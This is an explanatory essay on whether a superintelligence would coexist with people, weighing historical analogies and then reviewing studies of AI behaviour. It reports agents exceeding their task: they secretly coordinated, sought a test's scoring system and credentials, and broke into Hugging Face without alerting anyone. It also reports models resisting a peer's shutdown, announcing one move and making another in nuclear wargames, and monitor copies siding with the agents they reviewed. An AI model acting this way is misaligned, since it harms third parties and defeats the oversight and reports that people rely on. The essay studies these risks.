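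If that is right, we should not expect an AI slightly cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Being twice as clever gets someone a slightly bigger share of the technology everyone else is already using, not technology that is twice as good. That share also depends on what society allows. An AI that cannot own property, earn wages or hold office might do superb work and gain no power from it, because the proceeds would go to its owners.

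This is a strong argument against a single, slightly superhuman AI taking over quickly, but a much weaker one against many copies of it doing so. If the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, it took 300,000 years of human work. Thirty copies that thought 10,000 times faster than people, as in MIRI's picture of a superintelligence, could do that much thinking in a year. They would still have to wait for the factories, which took up most of the project's workforce.

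Copies of an AI could also immediately share what each one learns. Grace concedes that AIs are probably better than humans at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating, which might put them in an even stronger position than the simple argument from intelligence suggests. Some knowledge is not written down, such as how to run a particular factory well, but an AI could learn much of it by working there. On the cultural view, then, the winner is whoever accumulates and shares knowledge fastest, rather than whoever is most intelligent. Neanderthals may have been as intelligent as sapiens and lost because they accumulated and shared knowledge more slowly.

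### Reasons history may be too pessimistic

Gorillas did not shape what humans became, whereas people are making AI and can try to make it kind. LeCun told Bengio that controlling machines would be much easier than controlling people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, whereas children need years of education and companies need a system of laws. In practice, developers reward certain behaviour in training and then try to find out what the system has learned, which makes them more like Boudry's dog breeders than like engineers designing a bridge. LeCun's argument is therefore less reassuring than it would be if developers wrote their systems' objectives line by line.

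AIs also learn from human writing. Grace points out that image generators learned to draw convincing faces and almost never leave out the nose. If AI learned human values as well as it learned faces, its mistakes might be small enough to live with, since people already live with neighbours whose values differ from their own. But an AI could know exactly what people value without valuing it, and Grace accepts that an AI that only pretended to share its makers' values would undermine this argument. An AI could also learn bad values from human writing, which includes Cortés's accounts of conquest as well as Las Casas's condemnation of its cruelty.

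An AI has different physical needs from people, so it could thrive in deserts or in orbit, where it would hardly get in anyone's way. In the competition model from the Neanderthal case, however, different needs only delay the harm to people unless the AI stops growing or goes elsewhere. Suppose there are as many machines as people, and each machine uses only a thousandth of what a person needs. People would barely notice. But if the number of machines doubled every year, there would be more than a thousand per person after ten years, and they would take everything. If each machine used only a millionth, this would happen after twenty years.

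Finally, an early superintelligence would depend on human workers, unlike conquerors who wanted empty pasture. The protection this gives people would also run out, for the reasons Butler gave in 1863.

### Reasons history may be too optimistic

Every weaker society that saved itself by learning from stronger ones, as Japan did, was as intelligent as they were. Nobody has seen a weaker party catch up with a stronger one when the gap in intelligence was as large as that between apes and humans, and the gap between humans and a superintelligence could be even larger.

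Human conquerors were also few in number, and a new soldier took twenty years to raise. Cortés therefore needed Tlaxcalan allies and Britain needed Indian troops, which gave the people they ruled some leverage. An AI could copy its best general or engineer as fast as it could find computers to run the copies. It might need human allies at first, but it would have no reason to keep sharing power with them.

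Weaker peoples often benefited from disputes among stronger ones, such as those between the Spanish Crown and its settlers. If the copies of one AI stayed united, none of them would speak up for the weaker side.

The most important difference is probably that a superintelligence with its own robots would not need human labour. Refusing to cooperate worked for Indians against the British, but it would do such a superintelligence no harm.

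Most of the reassuring differences start strong and fade, while the worrying ones grow as AI becomes more capable. Judging by history therefore probably leads us to overestimate the danger from an early superintelligence and underestimate the danger from a later one. Training is the main exception, because if it can make an AI care about people in a way that lasts, that protection would not fade.

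### Hinton's mother and baby

By contrast, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, draws an analogy to motherhood. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one (Fortune, 2025). He wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said.

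Hinton does not share LeCun's confidence that AI will lack dangerous drives. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes his prediction that smart AI agents will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. Hinton also applies this reasoning, known as instrumental convergence, in humanity's favour. A mother would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her baby, because she would foresee what might happen to the baby. He likewise expects that most caring AIs would not want to remove their own maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die.

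He has continued to make the case. TechCentral.ie (2026) mentions a Canadian radio interview in February 2026 and quotes his remark that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". The article also criticises the view of gender behind the idea.

By Bartha's tests, the analogy is a poor forecast. Mothers care for babies because of how evolution works. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping a relative spreads if

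*r* × *B* > *C*

where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely they are related. For a mother and her baby, *r* is one half, so care spreads if the baby gains more than twice what the mother loses. An AI and a human share no genes. With *r* at zero, nothing of the kind would make an AI maternal. Hinton would presumably agree, since he is describing something for developers to build.

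LeCun, who often disagrees with Hinton, largely agreed with him. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun observed that humans and many other species extend their parental instincts to helpless creatures of other kinds, even ones they might otherwise eat. So care, once it exists, can reach beyond the relatives it evolved for. LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own plan to hardwire objectives and guardrails into AI. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"...* reports that he thinks the two essential guardrails are empathy and submission to humans. But mothers don't submit to their children, and an AI built to submit would let people switch it off. Both men think developers must build care into AI, but they seem to want different relationships between AI and people.

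LeCun has also suggested an alternative to the "only model". Harrison Dupré, in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quotes his remark that most people have no trouble leading others who are smarter than they are, as politicians and generals do with their advisers. This works partly because the gap in intelligence is small, the advisers want their salaries, and the law supports the leader's authority. None of these conditions would necessarily hold for a superintelligence.

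Even if Hinton's proposal succeeded perfectly, people would have less control than his wording suggests. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. This is the first grade of coexistence with very good care. Real babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, but humans might never outgrow the need for an AI mother unless she helped them to. It is also unclear whose mother she would be, which matters because parents often put their own children first.

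### How few independent cases there are

Several analogies that support the same conclusion are stronger than one, but only if they are more or less independent. The 57 species of very large plant-eaters look like 57 tests of what a dominant species does, and 46 of them ended in extinction. But humans were the dominant species every time. Statisticians often correct for this sort of overlap by calculating an effective number of cases:

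n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes are correlated, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for cases that always agree. If ρ is 0.1, the 57 species count as about nine independent cases. If it is 0.5, they count as about two, and finding a thousand more extinct species would not raise the number above two. Nobody knows the value of ρ. The 57 cases would be plenty for a question about humans, such as what they would do on a newly discovered island, but they may count as little more than one for a question about dominant minds in general.

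There is so little independent evidence that a writer can get a survival rate anywhere from 0 to 100% by choosing among accurate examples. None of the four best-known other human species survived as a distinct people. Of the giant plant-eaters, 19% of species survived, while nearly all mammals weighing under 10 kg did. All seven conquered or threatened societies compared earlier have living descendants, though some came very close to having none.

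Choosing cases by their causes, before looking at how they ended, would remove some of this freedom. Humans breed slowly, as mammoths did, so the same amount of hunting would threaten humans more than it would threaten mice. But few people expect a superintelligence to hunt humans for food. If the expected danger is an industry that overheats the planet, size and breeding rate matter much less, and the Devonian plants may be a better precedent than the mammoth hunters.

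People on both sides mostly accept the same facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to compare the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Podcast guests are not a random sample, but the pattern fits the arguments over history well.

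In one of their examples, LeCun reasons that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, replies that this pattern depends on getting a second chance, which extinction would not allow. More historical examples would not resolve this disagreement. They also could not show whether an AI cares about people, the one cause that remains unknown at both stages in the table. Researchers have to study AI systems themselves to find that out.

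## How AI systems have treated other AIs and people so far

Most recent studies of how AI systems treat one another and people are about language models, which learn to predict human text and are then trained further on tasks and people's ratings. If a superintelligence is developed from such models, their behaviour may hint at how it would behave, but that behaviour is easy to misread. A model that attacks a rival may only be responding to a test set up to encourage attacks, or repeating what people have written about rivals. If the behaviour comes from training, developers might be able to train it away.

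### Copies that worked together

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 700 went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the three METR investigators was Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate of deaths from an AI takeover came up earlier.

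Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They treated one another as partners, sharing discoveries, taking on work that other agents assigned, and passing on their notes when their own time was running out. METR did not notice any agents that exploited the others' work without contributing. Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own test so that the others could learn something.

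Volunteering may have required very little concern for the other agents. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its test, and giving up that chance would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others would gain three passes on average, so the agent should volunteer even if it values another agent's pass at only 1% of its own. Many of the real volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances. Another agent cancelled a risky experiment because it judged that the benefit would not outweigh the danger to its own test.

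METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face at its busiest time. Of these, 97 wanted information about how OpenAI would score the test, or access to the scoring system, and 66 had a broader interest in acquiring credentials or infrastructure. This is fairly good evidence for instrumental convergence, since the agents sought access far beyond what their task required. It also fits the argument about displacement, because the agents weren't hostile to Hugging Face but harmed it to get something it had.

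Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the email manipulative. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

The test's set-up explains part of this. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. Agents may also have mistaken one another's messages for legitimate instructions. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's brief did not include finding out whether that training caused the behaviour.

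The incident shows that copies of one model can cooperate on a large scale without anyone asking them to. It is weaker evidence that different models would cooperate. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did join in, but both models came from the same company, and no agent had to fail for another to pass. Two superintelligences competing for the same chips would have much more reason to work against each other.

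### Whether AIs favour their own kind

Cooperation among AIs would be more worrying for people if AIs also preferred one another to humans. Laurito and colleagues tested for this preference in *AI-AI Bias* (2024; final version in *PNAS*, 2025). They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models describe the same items. Each model then chose between a human's description and a model's, and saw every pair in both orders.

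The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time. If GPT-4's descriptions had simply been better, the human judges should have preferred them too. The models' preference was weaker for papers and films, where they picked the AI version a little over 60% of the time on average.

Żatuchin reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (October 2026) to see whether each model favoured its own writing. On products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, after allowing for differences between the models, the extra preference for their own writing was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a five-point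 preference, but it could easily have missed one of two or three points.

The models therefore seem to favor AI writing in general rather than their own in particular. Żatuchin cites earlier work in which models gave higher scores to text they found predictable, whoever had written it. Models trained on similar text in similar ways would find each other's writing predictable, so they could prefer it without seeing AIs as a group they belong to.

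AIs could still put people at a disadvantage without any human or machine intending it. Suppose AI shopping assistants choose between two equally good shops and pick the one with AI-written descriptions 78% of the time. The owner who writes her own descriptions would get 22 of every 100 sales instead of 50. She could avoid most of the loss by letting an AI write them, so this is a mild kind of displacement. The five models are also several generations old now.

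In tests involving shutdown, AI models' behavior looks more like loyalty. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested, from several developers, misbehaved in some way to protect another model. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompts did not mention protecting a peer, and that the models learned of their relationship with the other model from documents the researchers had put in the test environment.

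A later article in Fortune (2026) gives some possible explanations. The models may be imitating how people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The researchers also mention "something resembling AI solidarity". The difference matters for coexistence because a general aversion to harm would protect humans too, while solidarity among AIs could turn them against us. One way to tell the two apart would be to put a person in the threatened model's place.

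### Models as rival powers

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could differ. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

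At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models could make eight kinds of concession, but none ever did, even when losing badly. They did sometimes reduce the violence. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident generated at random by the simulation turned a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war.

The models' announcements were a poor guide to what they would do when the stakes were high. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at the middle levels, where nuclear use became a possibility, it went further than announced 70% of the time. This supports Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's doubt that AIs could rely on one another's promises. In every game about a rising power and a declining one, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted, much as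 Fearon's theory of preventive war would predict. But Payne had told them in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, which partly supplied the argument.

The same model could also behave very differently depending on whether a game had a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training on people's ratings had given it a strong reluctance to escalate, which gave way once restraint meant certain defeat.

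*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), by two wargaming specialists, argues that nobody should be surprised when language models escalate in wargames. Public writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, and says little about backing down or living with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. If the models have learned from this material, their decisions in the games partly reflect those of human strategists and are not an independent test of how powerful minds behave. Such a model could still escalate if someone gave it real weapons.

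*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closer to testing how a model acts when its side has a decisive strategic advantage. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest over a resource. A strike would destroy the opponent and win the contest, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent ran each situation 30 times per model. The table gives the percentage of English-language runs in which each model launched.

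| Model | Losing, 10% to 55% | Level, 30% each | Winning, 55% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column matters most for coexistence, because a country winning 55% to 10% in the final round has no need to destroy anyone. Four of the nine models still did so every time they were in that position.

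However, the prompt described the exercise as an academic game, stated that the model's leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians. Launching was the best move under those rules. The results are therefore weak evidence of the models' preferences, but they do show that many of them raise no moral objections on their own when a game's rules don't include moral considerations.

Some of the restraint was also fragile. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs while winning. When the prompt stayed in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate fell to 37%. Touchent tentatively suggests that this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on the victims. If so, the model's decision depended partly on which human writing it drew on, and a settled attitude to rivals should not change with the language the model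 reasons in.

The experiment gives some support to Bostrom's view that what restrained Truman might not restrain an AI. It also supports Pinker's point that intelligence does not determine motives. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were both among their makers' most capable models, yet when already winning, one always launched and the other never did.

### Repeated games and a shared fishery

Models can be much more cooperative when the game rewards cooperation. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. According to Payne, OpenAI's models did disastrously against hostile opponents because they kept cooperating. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that betrayed it, while Claude adapted to whoever it faced. If models had to compete for survival in a hostile population, the most generous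 ones would be eliminated first, which is the kind of selection Hendrycks fears.

*Social Priors* (2026) tests groups of five agents that share a fishery. The researchers trained some versions of a model to be more prosocial and others to be more antisocial. Groups of prosocial agents kept the fish stock going substantially longer than groups of antisocial ones. But when one antisocial agent joined four ordinary agents that could sustain the fishery by themselves, no group lasted the full twelve months.

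In the first month of one run, the antisocial agent caught 30 tons while each of the others caught 10. Suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish and whatever is left doubles each month, up to that limit. Five catches of 10 tons leave 50, which grow back to 100, so the group can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If one agent takes 30 and the other four take 10 each, only 30 tons remain, and they grow back to 60. The group would need 70 to repeat those catches the next month, so the fishery collapses.

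The researchers deliberately created the antisocial agent, so the result does not show how often such agents would arise on their own. It does count against the hope that humanity would be safe if a few AIs out of fifty were aligned, because four of the five agents here behaved well and the group still failed. A well-behaved majority would need a way to restrain the others, as fishing communities do when they fine people who overfish.

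### Whether copies count as one agent

Payne's games show that copies of the same model do not always act as one party. Assigning two copies the roles of opposing leaders was enough to make them rivals. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their war by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2, in a different scenario, played for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons.

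The agents in the OpenAI incident fell in between. They had similar aims but separate tests and memories, and they sometimes interfered with one another. One agent was alarmed to find that another had apparently overwritten its work. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't reveal the sender's aims, so it falls well short of the mutual mind-reading that some writers expect will make AI agreements hold.

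These disagreements made little difference to Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents were attacking it, and the few that objected did not stop the rest or warn anyone. Copies of a superintelligence could likewise disagree over details and still act as a singleton towards everyone else.

It would also be risky to rely on one copy of a model to watch another. In METR's investigation, the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that these copies tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated those agents were. The investigators saw no sign that the copies had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed.
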